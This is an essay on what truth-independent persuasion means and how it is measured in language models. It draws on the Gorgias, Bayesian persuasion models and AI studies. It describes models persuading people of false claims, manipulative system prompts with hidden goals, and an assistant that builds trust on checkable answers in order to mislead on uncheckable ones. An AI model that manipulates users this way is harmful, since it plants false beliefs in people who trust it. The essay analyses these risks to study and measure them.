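# Persuasion that works for false beliefs as well as true ones: how it is defined and how it is measured in language models

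## Persuasion, teaching and truth

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force or threats. It includes most of what advertisers, barristers, doctors and teachers do. The definition applies whether the claim is true or false. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, explain, advise and argue in conversation, so an old question now matters in practice. Is there a skill of persuading that works just as well when the claim is false? And if a model has that skill, can its developers remove it without making the model worse at explaining things?

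Suppose two people have the same high blood pressure. A doctor tells one of them what the condition does to arteries and how many similar patients a tablet has helped, and convinces her that she should take it. A quack tells the other what "toxins" do to arteries and how many similar patients a herbal cleanse has helped, and convinces him that he needs no tablet. Counting only convinced patients would give the doctor and the quack equal scores, and would not show which patient now holds a true belief. Knowing who was sincere would not show this either, because the quack may believe every word and an honest doctor may be relying on a trial that later turns out to be wrong.

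Successful persuasion can still be evidence. If doctors convinced nine patients in ten and quacks only one in ten, an onlooker who heard that a patient was convinced could infer quite a lot about who had persuaded them. The onlooker could infer less if the two rates were closer, and nothing if they were equal.

Some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion" for influence by reasons and evidence, which would make it arguable whether the quack persuades. Research on AI mostly uses a broader sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority, as long as the influence comes through communication rather than force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for both rational persuasion and manipulation. Accounts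 of manipulation differ, but it roughly means exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defends the broad usage because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix the methods, and because there may be no clear line between them, as when someone uses facts selectively.

The broad sense of persuasion also covers teaching. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) adopts a textbook definition in which advising and educating are both names for persuasion. Even rational persuasion can lead to false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who accepts good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They use the case to make a point about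 harm, but the person's belief that the meal would do the child good is also false, even though the reasons for it are sound as far as they go.

### Belief and knowledge in the *Gorgias*

The question goes back at least to Plato. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, from around 380 BC, Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, what his art is. Gorgias answers that rhetoric produces persuasion. Socrates replies that other arts do too, since anyone who teaches arithmetic persuades pupils about numbers, and he asks what kind of persuasion the orator produces.

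Socrates distinguishes learning something from merely believing it, because a belief can be false but knowledge cannot. Since people in both states have been persuaded, he concludes that there are two kinds of persuasion, one that produces knowledge and one that produces only belief. Gorgias concedes that an orator in a law court produces the second. Socrates adds a practical reason, that nobody could teach so large a crowd about such weighty matters in a short time.

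If this is right, persuasion that ends in knowledge cannot work for a false claim, so any persuasion that works equally well for true and false claims must be the kind that ends in belief. Such a belief can still be true. Gorgias boasts that he used to visit the sick with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded reluctant patients to take medicine or undergo surgery after the doctor had failed to persuade them. If the treatment was right, those patients acquired a true belief, although the same method would also have persuaded them to accept a useless treatment.

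Gorgias goes further and claims that an orator would beat a doctor in a contest before the Assembly for the post of city physician. Socrates makes him admit that this holds only in front of people who know no medicine. Before such a crowd the orator has, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation, "no need to know the truth of the actual matters"; a device for seeming to know is enough. The orator would lose this advantage before an audience of doctors, so any measure of how well a speaker persuades people of false claims depends on the audience as well as the speaker.

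Gorgias argues that if a man learns to box and then hits his father, that is no reason to banish the boxing teacher, who taught the skill for proper use. This defence assumes that a skill can be separated from its use, so a city can allow the skill and still police how people use it. Proposals to govern how language models use their persuasive ability, rather than to remove it, rest on the same assumption.

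### Persuasion by AI systems

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, Barnes (2021) describes tests that a persuasive system would pass instead of giving a formal definition. In the test for "highly competent" persuasion, a person is told that the AI may lie and can produce realistic fake videos, and then talks with it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person ends up trusting it more than other sources of information, at least for the next few days.

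Her two tests for "moderately competent" persuasion describe products that people might buy. A companion bot passes if, after some months, it sways its user about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, while someone else fully controls which opinions it conveys. An assistant bot passes if its correct answers on everyday matters, where the user can find out the truth, lead the user to consult it on questions where they can't.

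None of the three tests measures whether the beliefs the AI instils are true. In the assistant's case, accuracy is part of how the persuasion works, because the assistant gains the user's trust by correctly answering questions the user can check, and can then use that trust to persuade the user about things they can't check. Such a system might score very well on a simple count of true statements and still be able to instil a false belief about something important.

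*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts anything an AI system does that changes what its users believe as AI persuasion. Burtell and Woodside drop the usual requirement that the persuader intend the change, because they find it hard to say whether an AI system intends anything. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced through conversation that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had never meant it to convince him of this. Like Barnes's tests, the definition has no condition about truth, so it covers both a chatbot that corrects a user's arithmetic and one that talks the user into a conspiracy theory.

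The more familiar worry about advanced AI is that a system will plan over long periods and seek power against its makers' wishes. Barnes thought persuasion could do damage without any of that. Even a perfectly obedient model could do it if its owner wanted. She thought this danger might also arrive sooner, because a conversation lasts minutes and gives immediate feedback, which suits current training methods. She reckoned that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats with people paid $20 an hour. She feared damage to whole societies. At present, an idea spreads partly because it fits the facts, and people pass doctrines on imperfectly. Powerful persuasion would make transmission more faithful and "reduce the impact of truthfulness on the success of the ideology", which would favour the ideologies that are spread most aggressively. At the extreme, she feared stable authoritarianism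 or camps of believers sealed off from one another.

She guessed that persuasion, considered separately from the general problem of making AI systems do what people intend, was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as that problem. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be feasible at least a year before long-range planning, and called her figures "very made-up". She also listed reasons for doubt: humans evolved among manipulators and should be hard for strangers to fool, political canvassing seemed to have small effects, and what people say right after a conversation may not be what they later believe.

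The argument from timing has held up least well. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, so long-range planning has not obviously lagged behind persuasion. Barnes conceded in a note at the top of the essay that it focused too much on which would come first. The bigger risk, she wrote, may lie in a world where AI systems are under control in a narrow sense but persuasion still distorts how people reflect on their values, and that risk does not depend on persuasion coming first.

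### Capability and propensity

A language model first learns the patterns of language from an enormous body of text. Developers then refine it in post-training, for instance by training it on chosen examples or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see.

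Jones and Bergen distinguish three things that can make a model persuasive: examples of persuasion in its original training text, direct rewards for persuading in later training, and plain instructions, such as one to persuade somebody to give money to charity. Specifying the mechanism lets researchers describe a model as trying to persuade without assuming that it wants anything.

A model that persuades nobody may be bad at persuading, or it may not be trying. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". For persuasion, capability is how far a model can move beliefs when it tries, and propensity is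 how readily it tries, with or without being asked.

Capability and propensity also affect performance differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that more capability generally helps, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, a tutor fails if it never presses a pupil to give up a mistaken belief, but also if it presses on every point, including those where the pupil is right. A developer who wanted a useful tutor would therefore not aim for a propensity of zero.

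Experimenters can change what a model attempts without changing the model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this with two system prompts, both of which gave the model a hidden goal. One directed the model to use specific manipulative techniques to achieve the goal. The other did not, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The researchers counted how often manipulative techniques appeared under each prompt, which they call propensity, and separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Post-training, unlike a prompt, alters the model, and can change both what it attempts and how well it succeeds. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also separates the two, requiring developers to examine propensities alongside capabilities,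 according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

A model can favor true claims because of what it is willing to argue or what it is able to argue well. One model might be equally able to argue for true and false claims but argue only for the true ones. Another might argue for anything it is told to but do worse with falsehoods. The two could look identical in ordinary use, when nobody asks for lies. They would behave differently if someone rewrote the system prompt to request false claims, because the first model's refusal to argue for them depends on its training holding up against the new instructions, while the second model's weakness at arguing for them does not.

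Three questions follow. What would it mean for persuasion to be truth-independent, that is, to work about as well for false claims as for true ones? Can language models persuade in this way? Can developers remove this ability, or restrict its use, and still have a model that explains things well?

The third is hard because explaining draws on much the same skills as persuading. A good tutor and a good propagandist both find out what someone already thinks, pick the evidence that bears on it and answer that person's actual objection. Barnes saw a further difficulty in how developers train models. They can reward persuasion just by asking people whether they were convinced, but to reward correct explanation they need an expert to check it, which costs more and is harder to do at scale. She expected that training on ordinary customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what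 they want to hear, even if nobody intended to build a persuasive system.

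## Persuasion that works equally well for true and false claims

An onlooker could learn something from the doctor's and the quack's successes because the two succeeded at different rates. We can make the same comparison for a single persuader who argues for many claims, some true and some false. Let s_T be the chance that the persuader convinces a listener when the claim is true, and s_F the chance when it is false. Roughly, persuasion is truth-independent when s_T and s_F are equal. There are at least three ways to make this definition exact, and the same persuader can meet one version but not another.

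### Outcomes, evidence and dispositions

Under the definition by outcome, persuasion is truth-independent if its truth advantage is zero or close to it. The truth advantage is the success rate for true claims minus the success rate for false ones (s_T − s_F). A chatbot that convinces 80% of listeners of true claims and 80% of false ones has a truth advantage of zero. If it convinces 80% and 40%, its truth advantage is 40 percentage points. The number depends on the persuader, the audience and the set of claims, as does the orator's advantage over the doctor in the *Gorgias*. Experimenters can measure it by assigning a model to argue for claims they already know to be true or false, but they still have to choose a statistic.

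The definition by evidence concerns what a listener could infer from having become convinced, which depends on the likelihood ratio, s_T/s_F. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the listener starts at 50%, or odds of one to one. If the listener comes to accept 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 50%. If the rates are 80% for true claims and 40% for false ones, the ratio is 2, the odds become two to one, and the probability rises to 67%. Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the listener comes to accept 80 true and 40 false, so two thirds of the accepted claims are true.

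Remaining unconvinced also gives the listener evidence about whether a claim is true. If the listener accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, then out of 100 of each, the listener rejects 20 true claims and 60 false ones, so a rejected claim has only a 25% chance of being true.

If the two rates are exactly equal and above zero, the truth advantage is zero and the likelihood ratio is 1, so the two definitions agree. They can differ a lot on which rates count as "close". The table assumes a listener who starts at 50%.

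| s_T | s_F | Truth advantage | Likelihood ratio | Probability if convinced | Probability if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 40 points | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 75% | 5 points | 1.07 | 52% | 44% |
| 6% | 1% | 5 points | 6 | 86% | 49% |
| 99% | 94% | 5 points | 1.05 | 51% | 14% |

The last three persuaders have the same truth advantage, but the one that almost always fails provides strong evidence when it succeeds, and the one that almost always succeeds provides strong evidence when it fails. The rates themselves are useful for estimating how many false beliefs a chatbot will spread, while the ratio helps people judge whether to trust their own conviction.

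Under the definition by disposition, a persuader is truth-independent if it would have argued for the same conclusion as readily and as hard had the claim been false, perhaps in different words, whether or not its arguments succeed. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, compares chatbots with the sophists, who taught argument for money in ancient Greece, and describes a sophist as an "arguer for hire". ChatGPT will argue that eating meat is wrong, or that it is fine, depending on what the user asks for. McKenna likens this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. McKenna assumes that AI systems have no mental states, so they literally can't care whether what they say is true. The definition by disposition doesn't need that assumption, because it depends only on what the system would have produced.

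A truth-independent disposition can occur without a truth-independent outcome, and vice versa. A hired arguer who tells a room of cardiologists that a herbal cleanse unblocks arteries will argue as hard as he would for a real drug, and he will fail. His disposition is truth-independent, but he has a large truth advantage because his audience can spot the falsehood. An honest doctor who recommends only what good trials support will occasionally rely on a misleading trial, and her patients will believe her as readily as usual. Among the claims she argues for, s_T and s_F are equal, but she would usually not have argued for a claim if it had been false.

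Even a sincere persuader can be truth-independent by disposition, like a quack who would go on believing in his cleanse whatever the trials found.

The honest doctor's case shows that the likelihood ratio depends on whether we count the persuader's choice of what to argue for. Suppose a model in ordinary use argues for 90% of the true claims that come up and 10% of the false ones, and succeeds 80% of the time in either case. Out of 100 claims of each kind, it convinces users of 72 true ones and 8 false ones. A convinced user can therefore be 90% confident that the claim is true, although an experimenter who assigned the claims would find a truth advantage of zero. The evidence comes entirely from the model's propensity to argue for true claims, not its capability, so a new system prompt could remove it without the user noticing.

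### Weapons that work for either side

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), a Slate Star Codex essay, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander drew a closely related distinction between symmetric weapons, which work as well for the bad side as for the good side, and asymmetric weapons, which work better for the good side. The journalist Tim Harford had suggested that engaging documentaries and human stories might get people interested in facts again. Alexander replied that a health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can also make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. He assumed that if the film-makers were equally good, both films would convince people whatever the facts were.

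He thought the same was true of rhetoric, which had worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. A side that relies on symmetric weapons will win about half the time, and will only "win by coincidence". His example of an asymmetric weapon was logical debate, because the side that is right can usually find better evidence. He added that this holds in ideal conditions, which may never occur, and that debate is slow and works only on people willing to argue in good faith.

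People who disagree can still accept a method that favours the truth, as long as each side expects to be proved right. Alexander illustrates this with a parable about a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She proposes that they both take the medication. He agrees because he thinks she needs it, and the drug cures whichever of them is deluded.

His discussion of violence helps in interpreting measurements. Antifascists would probably beat fascists in a fight today, but only because they outnumber them, and they outnumber them because people had already rejected fascism on its merits. Fighting itself does not favour the truth. Similarly, a chatbot's advantage when arguing for true claims could come from what listeners already know, or from the larger stock of evidence that true claims tend to have, rather than from its method of persuasion.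 That advantage might then vanish with a less informed audience or an obscure topic.

Alexander's distinction doesn't exactly match the truth advantage. He mostly speaks of good and bad sides, and a good side can make false claims. Facts also aren't automatically an asymmetric weapon. His essay mentions that tobacco companies, to draw attention away from smoking, paid for accurate research into other causes of disease. This is close to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

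Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, set out three possibilities for how a claim's truth affects a language model's ability to persuade people of it. Models might do better with true claims, because there is more and better evidence for them and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. They might do equally well with both, if an argument can be compelling without good evidence. Or they might do better with false claims, because a persuader who can ignore the facts can make whatever argument is most compelling. The truth advantage would then be negative, and being convinced by a model would be a reason to doubt the claim.

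### What a rational listener allows

All of these rates depend on the listener, so it helps to know what a persuader could achieve against one who makes no mistakes. Economists usually model such a listener as a Bayesian, who revises beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then convicts, as the prosecutor wants.) The judge and prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report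 the full result truthfully.

With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and sometimes does so when the defendant is innocent. Let x be the chance that it incriminates an innocent person. An incriminating result then comes up with probability 0.3 + 0.7x, and the probability of guilt given that result is

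0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The prosecutor wants x to be as large as possible, but this fraction must be at least one half. That means 0.7x can be at most 0.3, so the best choice is x = 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts 60, twice as many as are guilty, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

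The judge's average belief hasn't changed. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. The average would stay the same whatever investigation the prosecutor chose, because if the judge expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she would already have reason to be more confident. The prosecutor gains only because the judge has to make a yes-or-no decision. He gets as many cases as possible just over the threshold for conviction and lets her confidence fall in the cases he would lose anyway.

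The prosecutor's s_T is 100% and his s_F is 3/7, about 43%, which gives a truth advantage of 57 points and a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The prior odds of guilt were three to seven, so a ratio of 7/3 is what he needs to bring the judge to even odds. If the prosecutor raised s_F to 100%, so that every investigation incriminated the defendant, the ratio would fall to 1, and the judge would still put the probability of guilt at 30% and convict nobody. The prosecutor's 30 wrongful convictions therefore depend on his investigation clearing the other 40 innocent people.

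A Bayesian who correctly understands the persuader also won't, on average, become more confident in false claims. For guilty defendants, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50%. For innocent defendants, it becomes 50% three times in seven and zero otherwise, so on average it falls from 30% to about 21%. No choice of investigation could make that average rise above 30%. If an experiment finds that a persuader raises people's average belief in false claims, those people either misjudged the persuader or did not update by Bayes' rule.

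The prosecutor also succeeds only because he must report whatever the investigation finds. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, doubts that this assumption suits most political campaigning, partisan media or lobbying. He begins instead with a sender who can say anything without penalty and wants the listener to believe the same thing whether or not it is true. Little proves that such a sender can never persuade a Bayesian listener. If some message worked, the sender would use it every time, true or not. The listener would know this, so she would learn nothing from the message and it would not persuade her.

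This persuader is truth-independent by disposition, so Little's result links that definition to the likelihood ratio, as long as the listener's only evidence is that the sender made the claim. Little lists five changes that make persuasion possible again: some messages are harder to send when they are false, the sender and listener share some interests, the listener can verify what the sender says, the sender has a reputation to protect, or the sender can commit in advance to a policy such as the prosecutor's. Each gives the listener some reason to expect the message more often when it is true. A language model can easily argue either side, so the first change offers little protection against it, though checking what the model says may offer more.

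These results imply that someone who knows a persuader is fully truth-independent, and reasons correctly, will not change their beliefs just because they find its argument convincing. So when a persuader has equal and high success rates, its listeners must either not know that it is truth-independent or not be reasoning correctly. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory, and found that it shifted beliefs about equally in both directions. The participants may still have reasoned well from a mistaken estimate of s_F, since someone who has mostly received accurate answers from chatbots may reasonably assume that this one is accurate too.

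Some researchers replace the human listener with another language model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses a simulated listener with instructions to act as a fully rational Bayesian who knows that the sender designed the message to influence it. The instructions don't include how often the sender's messages would sound convincing if the claim were false. Applying Bayes' rule to a persuasive message requires some estimate of that frequency, which an instruction to be rational can't provide.

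### When the persuader supplies the interpretation

In these models the judge always knows what a piece of evidence means, but real persuaders often argue about its meaning. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who add no new facts but offer a way to interpret facts the listener already has. It assumes that listeners can't come up with interpretations unaided, and that they adopt whichever one on offer makes the known facts most probable.

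In their example, an investor is considering backing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose last three succeeded. The entrepreneur's true chance of success has been the same every time. The investor doesn't know that chance and initially treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing three successes in five attempts, the investor would give the next company a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur argues that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If the investor accepts this, the estimate rises to 80%.

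The false interpretation also fits the record better. The chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1.7% under the true interpretation and 8.3% under the false one, because the false one puts a turning point where it fits the sequence. So an investor who carefully compares how well the two fit will choose the false one. The investor's mistake is to ignore that the entrepreneur saw the record before choosing where to put the turning point.

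This method has limits, because an interpretation that makes the facts unsurprising gives the listener little reason to change their mind. Persuaders therefore have to balance how well an interpretation fits the facts against how far it shifts the listener's beliefs. Nobody can convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw marks the next LeBron James, because nearly everyone makes free throws and such players are extremely rare. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that false interpretations often beat the true one, especially when the data are highly random, as in financial markets. Extra data can help the persuader by providing more places to claim a turning point. Private, tailored messages also help, because an interpretation that persuades one listener may not persuade another. Conversations with chatbots are private and easy to tailor.

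How easy it is to persuade someone also depends on the kind of claim. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, consider a listener who accepts that one thing causes another only when the data rule out every rival explanation. The persuader can't falsify data but can choose which variables to mention. No persuader can convince this listener that a real causal link runs in the opposite direction, but the listener can still mistake a correlation produced by a hidden common cause for a causal link.

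Suppose that an MBA does nothing for earnings, and that ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn more. A business school points to data on job experience. Experience and having an MBA are unrelated in the whole population but correlated among people with similar earnings. If the listener considers only the degree, experience and earnings, the only explanation that fits this pattern is that both experience and the degree raise earnings. The school has said nothing false about the data. An employer who wants to correct the mistake must identify every common cause. If the employer mentions only ability, the correlation due to social skills still looks like an effect of the degree.

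Showing that A causes B often requires only one or two well-chosen variables, but showing that it doesn't requires all of their common causes. So if the false claims in an experiment were mostly "A causes B" and the true ones mostly "A doesn't cause B", the persuader might do better with the false claims just because causal links are easier to establish than to rule out. A fair comparison of s_T and s_F requires the same types of claims on both sides.

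### Does persuasive AI undermine argument?

Alexander had encountered something like the truth-independent persuader in books about ancient history. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, also on Slate Star Codex, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's elaborate and mistaken revision of that history. The book seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

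This gives an estimate of s_F without knowing any of the answers, because if five incompatible theories each convince a reader, at least four of them have convinced him of something false. Alexander concluded that in this field he should ignore how convincing an argument sounded, keep his prior belief, and trust the professors of archaeology. He applied the rule only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knew little about. He thought that people who never adopt the rule are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

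*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, extends the worry to beliefs formed through argument in general. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training may leave it less than reliably truthful. If so, the paper argues, persuasive AI-written arguments will be everywhere, and people will lose their warrant (roughly, their justification) for beliefs they form by following arguments.

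Philosophers call this mechanism undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on some evidence, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false. If someone reads 20 degrees on a thermometer and then learns that the needle is stuck, they no longer have a reason to believe it is 20 degrees, although it may be. According to the paper, learning that highly persuasive and unreliable AI is common similarly gives people a reason to stop relying on how convincing they find an argument.

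The damage could spread to honest human arguments, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose human arguers convince a listener of 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a listener who starts out 50% confident in a claim and becomes convinced should end up 75% confident. Now suppose AI arguers convince the listener of 90% of claims, whether true or false. If half of all arguments come from AI and the listener can't tell which, the combined rates are 75% and 55%, and a convinced listener should end up only 58% confident. The human arguments are as good as before, but the listener can no longer give them as much weight.

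The loss of warrant would be smaller if listeners could tell who wrote what. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) discusses a post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that knowing an expert human wrote a text is evidence that it deserves attention, even if an AI could have produced the same words. Readers have limited time and ability to check details, so they need evidence about the quality of the evidence. One commenter, Eli Alshanetsky, agreed that an expert's own wording has value but objected that there is no public way to verify that a human wrote something. Another, Dale Miller, thought that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that authorship then hardly matters. If Miller is right, institutions that check arguments could restore some of the lost warrant without identifying the author.

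The best reply to the loss-of-warrant argument is that a good reason is good whatever its source. McKenna imagines someone who becomes less confident that taxes on the rich should rise after considering a chatbot's arguments against raising them. That person has responded rationally to new evidence. McKenna accepts that listeners often can't check empirical claims and have to judge the source instead. But people also lie and make mistakes, and the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often an ill-informed friend, so the worry is justified only if there is some reason to think that AI is much less reliable than people.

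The reply is strongest when the listener can check the argument. Deliberati, in *Informativeness and Persuasiveness*, gives the example of a worked solution to a maths problem, which can change someone's belief about the answer without telling them anything new about the world. A reader who can follow each step will rarely accept a wrong solution, so s_F is low even if the writer was willing to give one. Checking the steps justifies the reader's belief even if the writer is unreliable.

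The advice to "respond to good reasons" is harder to follow when people can't check a claim. Alexander thought he was responding to good reasons every time he changed his mind about Velikovsky. The investor compared the interpretations sensibly and still chose the false one. McKenna's reply also concerns a milder case than the one the paper describes. He sets malicious users aside, assumes AI is about as persuasive as people, and suspects that human wariness will stop it from ever becoming much more persuasive. The loss-of-warrant argument assumes that AI will become much more persuasive than people. If that is right, and AI is no better at convincing people of true claims than of false ones, then people would lose warrant, but only on questions they can't check.

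### Hard cases

People don't agree on what would make some claims true, such as "Eating meat is wrong", or even whether anything could. Without a truth value, s_T and s_F are undefined. A partial solution is to have the persuader argue both sides to similar audiences. Suppose it convinces 60% of one group that eating meat is wrong and 60% of another that it isn't. Whichever answer is correct, the persuader does equally well arguing for the true one and the false one, so its truth advantage on this question is zero. If the rates were 70% and 50%, its truth advantage would be either +20 or −20 points, with no way to tell which.

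Comparing persuasion rates for true and false claims only works if there is a correct answer. Without one, we can say at most that the persuader argues equally well for either side. A difference between the two rates may also reflect what the audience already thought. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia use a Bayesian model to show how people who share the same evidence can rationally move further apart when their background assumptions differ. They argue that effective persuasion then works by aligning those assumptions, and report that 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, fit the predicted pattern. A dispute about values may rest partly on factual assumptions, such as whether fish feel pain. A persuader's truth advantage could be measurable on those assumptions even when it isn't on the main question.

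Other claims are true or false, but nobody can yet determine which. The persuader can still be asked to argue both sides of these claims, but researchers often sort them by how plausible experts find them. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence, while noting that not all such theories are false. Sorting errors make a persuader's success appear to depend less on truth than it does. Suppose the real persuasion rates are 80% for true claims and 40% for false ones, and one claim in ten on each list belongs on the other. The measured rates will then be 76% and 44%, which reduces the apparent advantage of true claims from 40 points to 32.

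Results from checkable claims may not carry over to uncheckable ones. A model might have a large truth advantage in arithmetic, because users catch its mistakes, but none in predictions about the economy in thirty years. Barnes's imagined assistant bot, which is accurate wherever its user can check, could show this pattern.

The last hard case is a true belief held for bad reasons. An honest tutor might convince pupils of 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A second tutor, who invents a supporting study whenever a claim is true and never when it is false, might convince them of 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The second tutor's truth advantage is 60 points and the honest tutor's is 40, so the second tutor scores better because it fabricates evidence. Its pupils' resulting beliefs are also more likely to be true. But the pupils' reasons for the true beliefs are fictitious,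 and a pupil who discovers that the study doesn't exist may abandon the true belief.

Persuaders who care about the truth can have a motive to behave like the second tutor. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when rivals compete to explain the same facts, someone who wants listeners to hold correct beliefs often does better to offer a false interpretation that leads to the right conclusion. The true interpretation may fit past events loosely, because many of them were due to chance, and a rival can then displace it with a story that fits them better. A false story that fits the past closely and gives the right forecast is harder to displace. Listeners who accept it have what Socrates called belief without knowledge, but they would still be included in a count of people convinced of true claims.

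## Manipulation, deception and misleading with true statements

Most people would say that the tutor who invents studies to support true claims manipulates its pupils, even though it has a larger truth advantage than the honest tutor. Manipulation and truth-independence must therefore be different. How they are related depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Five cases help compare their accounts.

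- Fear appeal: a health agency that warns only about real dangers shows smokers a photograph of a diseased lung, to convince them that smoking causes lung cancer.
- Honest error: a doctor argues carefully for a drug because a well-run trial found that it worked. The result was a fluke, and the drug does nothing.
- Flattery: a nurse wants a patient to give up a medical myth. She tells him that a man as sharp as he is must have seen through it already. She doesn't think he is sharp, but he drops the myth, without noticing that the compliment is what moved him.
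- Selected facts: a company sells a supplement that does nothing. It instructs its chatbot to describe, accurately, the two trials in which the supplement seemed to work, and never to mention the eight in which it didn't.
- Barrister: a barrister argues that her client was at home on the night of a burglary. She would have argued the opposite just as hard for the prosecution, and everyone in court knows it.

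### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Perhaps the most natural idea is that manipulation changes what people think or do by bypassing their reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case, if it worked as well as popular stories suggest. A message that flashed by too fast to notice could make someone want a drink without giving them anything to think about.

Taken literally, this definition leaves out nearly everything that people call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten everyday tactics, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and exaggeration, and concludes that none of them bypasses deliberation completely. Some manipulators even depend on their targets' deliberation. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists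 but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His plan works only if the voters infer from what they hear that he is like them.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, but the pictures aren't obviously manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview isn't manipulative either, even though a good suit is poor evidence of how someone behaves at work. We could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then we would need to know which emotional appeals are legitimate, which is close to what we were trying to define.

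Non-rational methods tend to work whatever the facts are. A photograph of a diseased organ could frighten people away from a harmless product as well as a harmful one. But a persuader can be truth-independent without using them, as the barrister is when she uses only evidence and argument.

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when a surgeon tells them 90% survive it than when told 10% die, and few patients would notice that the wording had swayed them. The definition also distinguishes manipulation from arguments and threats, which people usually recognise.

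In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can be open. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that Janice still made up her own mind. They can say that her father coerced her if she couldn't resist the guilt, and that otherwise she gave in to a bad reason.

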